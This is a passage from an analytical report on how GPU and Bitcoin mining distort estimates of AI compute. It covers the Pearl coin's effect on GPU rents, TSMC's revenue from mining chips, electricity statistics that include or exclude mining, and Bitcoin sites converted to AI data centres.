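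Basu's best evidence is the timing. Alpha-miner came out on 15 May, and within days more than 95% of RTX 3090s were in use. Rents for the RTX 3080, 4080 and 4090 soon rose by nearly half. Mining probably caused most of that sudden jump, but the data do not support a figure as precise as 23 points.

The coin's price dropped to about $0.14 on 23 July, according to Edubourse's *Pearl (PEARL)* (2026), more than 90% below its May peak. If mining was holding up cheap rents, they should have fallen back that month unless AI users had taken the miners' place. Basu's rent data end before then, so they can't show whether this happened.

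The marketplace is also tiny compared with the Pearl network. Basu estimates that Vast.ai had about 2,000 cheap machines, so a 37-point rise in use means about 740 more were busy. Even with eight GPUs each, those machines would have made up less than 2% of the network, which was then equivalent to 320,000 RTX 3090s. A small fraction of Pearl's miners was enough to fill the marketplace, and its rents cannot show how mining affected the much larger market for data-centre GPUs.

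Basu estimates that the price rise costs people renting cheap GPUs $600,000 a year. The calculation (2,000 machines × $0.15 × 8,760 hours × 23%) assumes that every machine is rented all year and that prices stay higher throughout. Most of this money goes to the cards' owners, so it is mainly a transfer, although Basu calls it a deadweight loss, meaning a loss to society as a whole. Society's loss is the electricity used for random multiplication and the AI work that people gave up when rents rose.

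### GPUs with few AI customers

Philpot quotes Luxor's GPU sales expert, Mike San Miguel, as saying that Pearl mining best suits GPUs without the fast networks that large AI training needs, and that it is "a great way to use up equipment". Mining needs little memory, storage or processor power beyond the GPU itself. If San Miguel is right, miners mostly use chips that AI companies do not want and that would otherwise sit idle, so they have little effect on what AI companies pay.

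Luxor has an interest in this view because it sells GPUs and serves miners. The Vast.ai data partly support it. Before Pearl, 43% of the cheap cards there were idle, so the first miners could rent GPUs that nobody else was using. By late May only 6% were idle, and miners were competing with AI users for cards. Basu also cites a miner who moved five RTX 5090s from an AI rental service to Pearl and reported earning $220 a day.

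San Miguel's point holds for large clusters, but not for the many AI users who rent a single GPU. In September, Chinese providers had sold out of RTX 5090 servers, according to *H100 highest price in the Yangtze River Delta rises again* by SMM, a Shanghai price-reporting service. SMM attributed the shortage to people using AI models and did not mention mining.

The FP8 upgrade could weaken his argument further. The RTX 4090, the RTX 5090 and the H100 have circuits for FP8 arithmetic, but the RTX 3090 and the A100 do not. If FP8 doubles the speed of only the newer cards, mining will shift towards the GPUs that AI users want most.

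### Rental indices before and after the launch

Rents for data-centre GPUs were rising well before Pearl existed. According to SemiAnalysis, the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. That matches the rise Basu found for cheap cards, and it was complete a month before Pearl's first block. Ethereum had stopped paying miners more than three years earlier, so mining cannot explain the rise in H100 rents.

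Rents continued to rise after the launch. By late October, H200s cost 160% more to rent than in January, B200s (a Blackwell model) 120% more, and H100s 35% more, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The figures come from Ornn Data via the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Rents for the six-year-old A100 had also risen.

H200 rents rose more than H100 rents, which suggests that miners did not cause the increase. The two chips have the same processor, but the H200 has more memory and faster access to it. Mining uses little memory, so miners have no reason to pay much extra for an H200, and their demand should have raised H100 rents at least as much as H200 rents. AI companies do have a reason to pay more, because memory often limits how fast they can run large models.

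Rental price measures also differ in what they cover, and this difference matters more for the H100 than any plausible effect of mining. The table lists recent readings.

| Chip and measure | Date | Rent per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract | October 2025 | $1.70 |
| H100, one-year contract | March 2026 | $2.35 |
| H100, median offer on Vast.ai | 31 May 2026 | $4.18 |
| H100, index of actual transactions | Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 |
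| H100, median advertised rate | 12–18 October 2026 | $3.53 |
| B200, implied price | 28 November 2026 | $9.52 |
| B300, implied price | 28 November 2026 | $10.85 |

The two October figures come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The advertised rate was 29% higher than the transaction price that month. Comparing a March contract price with the October advertised rate gives a 50% rise, while comparing it with the October transaction index gives 17%, though both comparisons mix two different measures.

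The newest indexes are further removed from the places where Pearl miners rent. Compute Desk, a company that publishes GPU rental prices, estimates the price of a year of reserved capacity in the United States from recorded transactions and cloud companies' published rates. Futures contracts that settle against its indexes began trading on 3 December, according to *Perpetuals.com and Compute Desk Bring Benchmark-Settled GPU Compute Futures* (2026). A miner's week-long rental of a gaming card doesn't enter such an index directly. Mining could still affect the index if providers raised their contract prices because they could earn more from miners.

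The most recent readings show no clear sign that miners are setting GPU rents. In the week to 28 November, rents for the B200, H100 and H200 rose and the B300's fell by 5.7%, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Pearl's coin reached its record price of about $2.48 that week, so rents should have risen broadly if miners were setting them. A single week is weak evidence, though, because contract rents adjust slowly.

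### Mining income through November

Renting a GPU to mine Pearl stopped being profitable for most people within two months of its launch. The table shows mining revenue from an RTX 5090 before electricity costs.

| Date in 2026 | Coin price | Network hash rate | RTX 5090 income per day | Income per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May | $0.61 | 24 EH/s | $17.19 | $0.72 |
| 3 June | $0.76 | 26.72 EH/s | $14.60 | $0.61 |
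| 22 June | $0.56 | 29.14 EH/s | $7.10 | $0.30 |
| 14 November | $1.54 | 83.66 EH/s | $5.30 | $0.22 |

Tom's Hardware reported the income for 31 May, which was about half an earlier estimate of $33.80. The 3 June figure combines Kryptex's data with MiningBoard's speed for the card, 305 TH/s. The last two rows add back the approximately $1.40 a day that MiningBoard had deducted for electricity.

On 31 May the cheapest RTX 5090 on Vast.ai rented for $0.30 an hour and the median one for $1.20. Mining Pearl on a card rented at the median price was already losing money, and by 22 June even the cheapest card only broke even. By mid-November a card earned less than it had in June, although Pearl's price had nearly tripled since then.

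An H100 earned more from mining than cheaper cards did, but it also cost far more to rent. In June, MiningBoard listed the H100 NVL, a version of the chip for standard servers, as the most profitable card for this kind of mining, at $10.83 a day after electricity. Renting out an H100 brought in about $66 a day at October's transaction price, so an owner with an AI customer would have given up most of the chip's income by mining instead.

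The hash rate nevertheless almost tripled between June and November, so most of the new miners were probably not paying market rents. People who already owned an RTX 5090 could still make nearly $4 a day after electricity in November. Some providers may also have been mining with GPUs they could not rent out, as CoreWeave once did with Ethereum.

Other miners may have accepted a loss in the hope that the coin would rise. Basu compares this to buying an option, which offers a chance of a large gain for a small outlay. The coin rose from $0.14 in July to $1.79 on 7 November, according to EconoTimes' *Pearl Leads Listed Crypto Gainers With an 8.45% Rise to $1.79* (2026), and to its record later that month. If the hash rate in late July was the same as in June, an RTX 5090 earned about $1.80 worth of coins a day, which would have sold for more than $30 at the record price. Daily profit figures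 leave out such gains, so they understate how much people may have been willing to pay for GPUs.

The price has since fallen again. On 5 December Pearl's coins in circulation were worth about $564 million, or roughly $1.41 each, according to Edubourse. At that price, an RTX 5090 would have earned a little under $5 a day if the hash rate had stayed at its mid-November level.

### Pearl's share of the world's AI compute

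At the end of May, Pearl's network ran at 24 EH/s, or 24 million TH/s. Basu divided this by 75 TH/s, the speed of an RTX 3090, to get 320,000 GPUs. An H100 does about 600 TH/s, so the same network equals about 40,000 H100s, or 34,000 to 48,000 given the range of 500 to 700 TH/s in Basu's data. Epoch AI put the world's AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January, and 40,000 is less than 0.3% of that total.

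Lord of Pearls' *AI Compute Onchain* (2026) gives a much larger figure, equating 24 EH/s with about 500,000 H100s doing AI work full-time. That would mean an H100 mines at only 48 TH/s, which is slower than an RTX 3060 Ti by Basu's figures. The estimate is about 12 times too high, and it counts the unpaid work as AI work.

Epoch does not count gaming cards, so the overlap between Pearl's network and the world total is well below 0.3%, unless the founders' own pool for H100s and H200s was very large.

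Pearl's network has since grown faster than the stock of AI chips. Its hash rate in mid-November was 83.66 EH/s, equivalent to about 139,000 H100s. Nockchain, the network behind the NOCK coin, adds the equivalent of another 23,000. According to 0xResearch, Nockchain had planned its matrix puzzle around the same research. Together, the two networks equal about 0.8% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that Epoch counted in March, and a smaller share of the larger stock in November.

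The FP8 upgrade may soon make these conversions unreliable. If it doubles the speed of newer GPUs, the hash rate could double without any new cards, and an analyst still using 600 TH/s per H100 would count twice as many GPUs as were running. This had probably not happened by mid-November, because MiningBoard would have listed an RTX 5090 running twice as fast as earning about $10 a day, unless its estimate still used the old speed.

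The value of the coins also limits how much miners can affect AI companies. In mid-November, Pearl's network paid out coins worth roughly $1.5 million a day. Renting 139,000 H100s at October's transaction price would have cost about $9 million a day. Even at the coin's record price, the daily payout would have been about $2.3 million, or a quarter of that rent.

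## Factory capacity and electricity figures that mix mining with AI

Bitcoin mining ASICs cannot run AI models, but the same factories make both mining and AI chips, and both run in buildings with large power connections. Estimates of AI demand based on a chip factory's sales or on electricity use may therefore include Bitcoin mining.

### Mining chips in TSMC's sales, 2017–18

TSMC manufactures chips for companies that design them, including Nvidia and Bitmain, the largest maker of Bitcoin mining machines. In October 2017 Mark Liu, one of TSMC's two chief executives, put third-quarter cryptocurrency revenue at $350 million to $400 million, according to TSMC's *Q3 FY2017 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2017). TSMC (2017) reported total revenue of $8.32 billion for the quarter, so mining supplied 4% to 5%.

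Total revenue had risen 17.9% from the previous quarter. Even if TSMC had earned nothing from mining in that earlier quarter, its other sales would have risen 12% to 13%. Revenue in the Computer category, which the analyst had asked about, grew 46%, and mining probably accounted for a large part of that.

TSMC sorted its business into four "growth platforms": mobile, automotive, the Internet of Things and high-performance computing (HPC). HPC covered CPUs, GPUs, gaming chips and some ASICs. TSMC's chairman, Morris Chang, told investors in January 2018 that it also included mining demand. In TSMC's *Q4 2017 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2018), Chang attributed the strong growth expected that year to AI and mining together, and declined to disclose mining revenue again. Outsiders therefore could not tell how much of HPC's growth came from AI.

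Mining's share was probably much larger by then. Analysts at Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimated that mining supplied around 10% of TSMC's revenue in the first half of 2018, and a commentator quoted in the Financial Times' *Bitcoin mining boom adds to chip price inflation* also put its share at a tenth during that boom. TSMC expected HPC to supply about 25% of its revenue in 2018. If both figures are right, mining made up about two-fifths of HPC revenue in those six months.

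In the first quarter of 2018, TSMC's revenue fell 8.2% from the previous quarter while its Computer revenue rose 30%, according to TSMC's *Q1 2018 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2018). The company cited mining as an example of the strong demand for high-performance computing behind its results. In the same call, it cut its growth forecast for the year from 10–15% to about 10% because smartphone sales were weak and mining demand was uncertain. By July, TSMC (2018) expected mining demand to fall in the following quarter.

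The fall in mining revenue also distorted HPC's growth. In January 2019, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said HPC revenue would fall by almost 10% in 2019 with mining included and rise slightly without it. CoinDesk's *Chip Maker TSMC Reports 'Big Drop' in Crypto Mining Revenue* mistakenly reported these as changes in 2018. If HPC revenue fell 9% with mining and rose 2% without it, and mining revenue stopped completely in 2019, mining would have made up about 11% of HPC revenue in 2018. Its 2018 share would be higher if some mining revenue continued.

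TSMC's spending on new factories is also an imperfect guide to AI demand. Chang said TSMC would not add capacity specifically for mining, because the demand was too volatile, but was adding capacity for high-performance computing as a whole. Mining could therefore have influenced TSMC's investment without TSMC citing it as a reason.

Miners and AI developers also competed for the same production lines. Mining chips used TSMC's 16-nanometre (nm) manufacturing process, and Nvidia's V100 AI chip used its 12 nm process. By April 2018, TSMC's lines for both processes were full. In a full factory, a mining order can delay an AI order, so AI chip sales may understate demand for AI chips, while total foundry sales may overstate it.

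### The quieter boom of 2021

Mining accounted for much less of TSMC's revenue in the next boom. Bernstein estimated that it would supply about 1% in 2021. Single Lunch's *How badly is cryptocurrency worsening the chip shortage?* (2021), a blog post, roughly estimated that Bitcoin mining took 4% of TSMC's 7 nm and 5 nm output that year. Those two generations brought in about half of TSMC's wafer revenue, so 4% of their output would be about 2% of the total. Both estimates are far below 10%.

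TSMC had become wary of miners by March 2021, when All About Circuits reported that the company had cited cryptocurrency's volatility as a reason for preferring consumer customers. It still took orders from miners. DigiTimes' *TSMC sees orders for cryptomining chips pick up* reported that Bitmain had ordered 5 nm chips, with production due to start in the third quarter of 2021.

These orders probably displaced few AI chips at first. In January 2021, Wei told analysts that the chip shortage was mostly in older generations, not in 7 nm or 5 nm chips (TSMC, *Q4 2020 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2021). Wei also named CPUs, networking chips and AI accelerators as the main areas of growth in HPC.

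TSMC's sales can also leave out some mining chips. According to Smid's *The next squeeze in bitcoin mining*, the mining-machine makers Bitmain and Bitdeer depend on TSMC, while MicroBT and Canaan use Samsung. If miners switched from Bitmain to MicroBT machines, TSMC's revenue would fall even if the amount of mining and AI computing stayed the same.

TSMC now gives investors a figure for AI that is narrower than its HPC revenue. In January 2025 it defined AI accelerators as GPUs, ASICs and memory controllers for training and running AI models in data centres, which excludes Bitcoin ASICs. By this measure, AI accelerators supplied close to 15% of TSMC's revenue in 2024, while HPC supplied 51%. Treating HPC revenue as AI revenue therefore overstates AI's share more than threefold, mostly because HPC includes other processors, such as those in PCs and ordinary servers.

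### Counting wafers by chip designer

Instead of starting from a foundry's sales, an analyst can start from the AI chips and work out how much factory capacity they needed. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes an estimate of this kind for chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in 2024 and 2025. Foundries make chips on discs of silicon called wafers, and cut each wafer into rectangular pieces called dies. For each chip model, Epoch calculates:

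wafers = chips made ÷ (dies per wafer × share of dies that work × share that survive packaging)

For example, suppose a wafer holds 60 dies, 70% of them work, 95% of those survive packaging and each chip needs one die. A wafer then yields about 40 finished chips, and a million chips need about 25,000 wafers. Chips built from two dies of the same size would need twice as many wafers.

Epoch starts with its own estimates of chip sales and adds chips that makers had produced but not yet sold. It estimates that about ten weeks pass between making a wafer and selling the finished chip, so it assigns 77% of the wafer demand from each quarter's sales to the previous quarter.

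Epoch estimates the total supply of wafers by dividing TSMC's reported revenue for each chip generation by an estimated price per wafer, about $20,000 for 3 nm and $17,500 for 5 nm. It then scales the result up, assuming that TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Mining ASICs made with these technologies are included in total supply but not in the AI count, so a surge in Bitcoin orders would not raise Epoch's estimate of how many wafers AI used.

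| Component | Share used by the four AI designers, 2024 | Share used, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers (3–5 nm) | 7.1% | about 10% |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 66% | about 90% |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | – | about 87% |

TSMC earned about $63.5 billion from 3 nm and 5 nm wafers in 2025. Counting all of that as AI spending would overstate AI's share about tenfold, mostly because it would include phone chips and other processors. Epoch thinks Apple alone probably uses more 3 nm wafers than all four AI chip designers combined.

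High-bandwidth memory and CoWoS, TSMC's method of joining processors to that memory, are much better indicators of AI demand. Bitcoin's calculation needs almost no memory, so its ASICs use neither. Nvidia's CMP 170HX, a card used to mine Ethereum, did have high-bandwidth memory, but Nvidia sold too few of them to matter at today's volumes.

Epoch's estimates avoid the mining problem but have other errors. Its median counts of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2025 were 4% to 13% higher than SemiAnalysis's, depending on the quarter. The AI count also leaves out other chip designers, such as Huawei.

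Chip production can also exceed the number of chips in use. Epoch counts roughly 600,000 to 700,000 of Nvidia's H20 chips that American export rules blocked from sale in 2025, and about 700,000 H200s that Nvidia reportedly held in stock at the end of that year. These chips used factory capacity without adding to the AI computing available to customers at the time.

### Electricity figures with and without mining

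Some official electricity figures combine data centres with mining, and others leave mining out. In January 2024 the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that data centres, AI and cryptocurrencies together used about 460 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2022. Cryptocurrencies accounted for about 110 TWh of that, or 24%. In 2025 the IEA published a figure of 415 TWh for data centres in 2024, which excludes mining.

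Excluding mining lowers the 2022 figure to about 350 TWh, so data centres' electricity use rose by about 19% in two years. Comparing the two totals directly would show a 10% fall. The 350 TWh is uncertain, as a separate IEA estimate for 2022 was 240 to 340 TWh without mining, which would imply faster growth.

The IEA's 2024 report projected that data centres and cryptocurrencies together would use 620 to 1,050 TWh in 2026, with a central estimate of just over 800. Cryptocurrencies accounted for about 160 TWh of that estimate, so attributing all of it to data centres would overstate their projected use by about a quarter. Removing mining still does not leave a figure for AI alone, because most data-centre electricity in those years went to ordinary computing.

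American estimates have the same problem. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centres used 176 TWh in 2023, excluding mining. The US Energy Information Administration put cryptocurrency mining at 0.6% to 2.3% of the country's electricity use that year, or roughly 25 to 91 TWh.

| Region and year | Without mining | With mining | Mining's share of the combined total |
|---|---|---|---|
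| World, 2022 | 350 TWh | 460 TWh | 24% |
| United States, 2023 | 176 TWh | 201–267 TWh | 12–34% |

The American range is wide partly because miners do not have to report their electricity use. The Energy Information Administration began a compulsory survey in early 2024 but dropped it after miners sued. Estimates therefore usually start from the hash rate:

power = hash rate × energy used per hash

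Bitcoin's network ran at 1,103 EH/s in late 2025, according to Blockspace's *Core Scientific releases Q3 2025 earnings, reports 45% boost to AI revenue* (2025). If the average machine used 20 joules per trillion hashes, the network drew about 22 gigawatts, or 193 TWh over a year. At 15 joules the result would be 145 TWh, and at 25 joules it would be 242 TWh. Subtracting an estimate of mining from a combined total for mining and AI can therefore produce an error of tens of terawatt-hours.

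GPU mining now adds little to these figures, because Pearl's estimated power draw at the end of May 2026 would total only about 1 TWh if sustained for a year.

### Bitcoin sites that switch to AI

Electricity figures become harder to interpret when a mining site changes its use. Bitcoin miners often have large grid connections, which can take years to obtain, so AI companies have started renting their sites. The best-documented example is Core Scientific, an American Bitcoin miner. It rents powered buildings to CoreWeave, the former Ethereum miner, which installs its own GPUs there.

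Core Scientific cut its own Bitcoin hash rate from 20.4 to 16.3 EH/s in the year to the third quarter of 2025, and Blockspace reported that it was diverting the power to AI. At 20 to 30 joules per trillion hashes, the machines it switched off would have used about 80 to 120 megawatts.

Revenue lagged behind the change. Core Scientific mined 55% less bitcoin in that quarter than a year earlier, but its revenue from mining for itself fell 16%, to $57.4 million, because bitcoin's average price rose 88%, according to Core Scientific (2025). In the next quarter, mining revenue was down 47% from a year earlier, to $42.2 million, while revenue from renting space rose from $8.5 million to $31.3 million, according to The Energy Mag's *Core Scientific Reports Q4 2025 Net Income of $216 Million* (2026). Mining still brought in most of the company's revenue.

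Four different power figures could describe Core Scientific's AI business in 2026:

| Power | What it covers |
|---|---|
| About 350 MW | Supplied to CoreWeave by early 2026 |
| 590 MW | Promised to CoreWeave by early 2027 |
| About 1,100 MW | Leased to all customers by mid-2026 |
| Up to 2,500 MW | Could eventually be leased under a partnership with AMD |

The last two figures come from Core Scientific (2026). The 1,100 MW is close to the sum of CoreWeave's 590 MW and about 530 MW that AMD agreed to lease. Counting the full CoreWeave contract as running in early 2026 would have overstated the capacity in use by about 70%, and counting all the power leased by mid-2026 would have tripled the early-2026 figure. Even 350 MW is an upper limit on what CoreWeave's chips were using, because a powered building may not yet be full of working chips.

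The error is small globally. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, the 240 MW difference between the first two figures would run about 170,000 of them. That is less than 1% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that Epoch counted in March 2026. But the error would grow if analysts made the same mistake for every mining company moving into AI.

IREN, another Bitcoin miner, has both converted old buildings and put up new ones for AI. In 2025 it began replacing mining machines with GPUs at its sites in British Columbia. That November it agreed to supply Microsoft with AI computing from new halls at Childress, Texas, where it was already mining Bitcoin. The deal covered 200 MW of computing equipment on a campus with 750 MW of power, so even with cooling included, Microsoft's share was less than half of the total.

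To see how the different counting methods go wrong, suppose a miner converts a 100 MW site from mining to AI in stages, using the existing buildings and grid connection. All figures are in megawatts.

| | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining | 100 | 30 | 0 |
| Halls closed for rebuilding | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| AI computing | 0 | 40 | 100 |
| AI estimate from the site's full power | 0 | 100 | 100 |
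| AI estimate from new construction only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Electricity the site uses | 100 | 70 | 100 |

Counting the site's full power as AI overstates AI power by a factor of two and a half during the conversion, but is accurate once the work is finished. Counting only new construction misses the AI computing at every stage. Total electricity use falls and then returns to its old level, so a figure that includes mining would show no overall growth. A figure that excludes mining correctly shows AI growing from nothing to 100 MW, but a grid planner who read that as new demand would prepare for 100 MW that the site was already using.

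Converting a 100 MW bitcoin mine to a 100 MW AI data center adds nothing to local electricity demand, but it can eventually raise worldwide use by nearly 100 MW. If bitcoin's price and the cost of mining stay the same, free entry should lead other miners to replace most of the mining that the site gave up.
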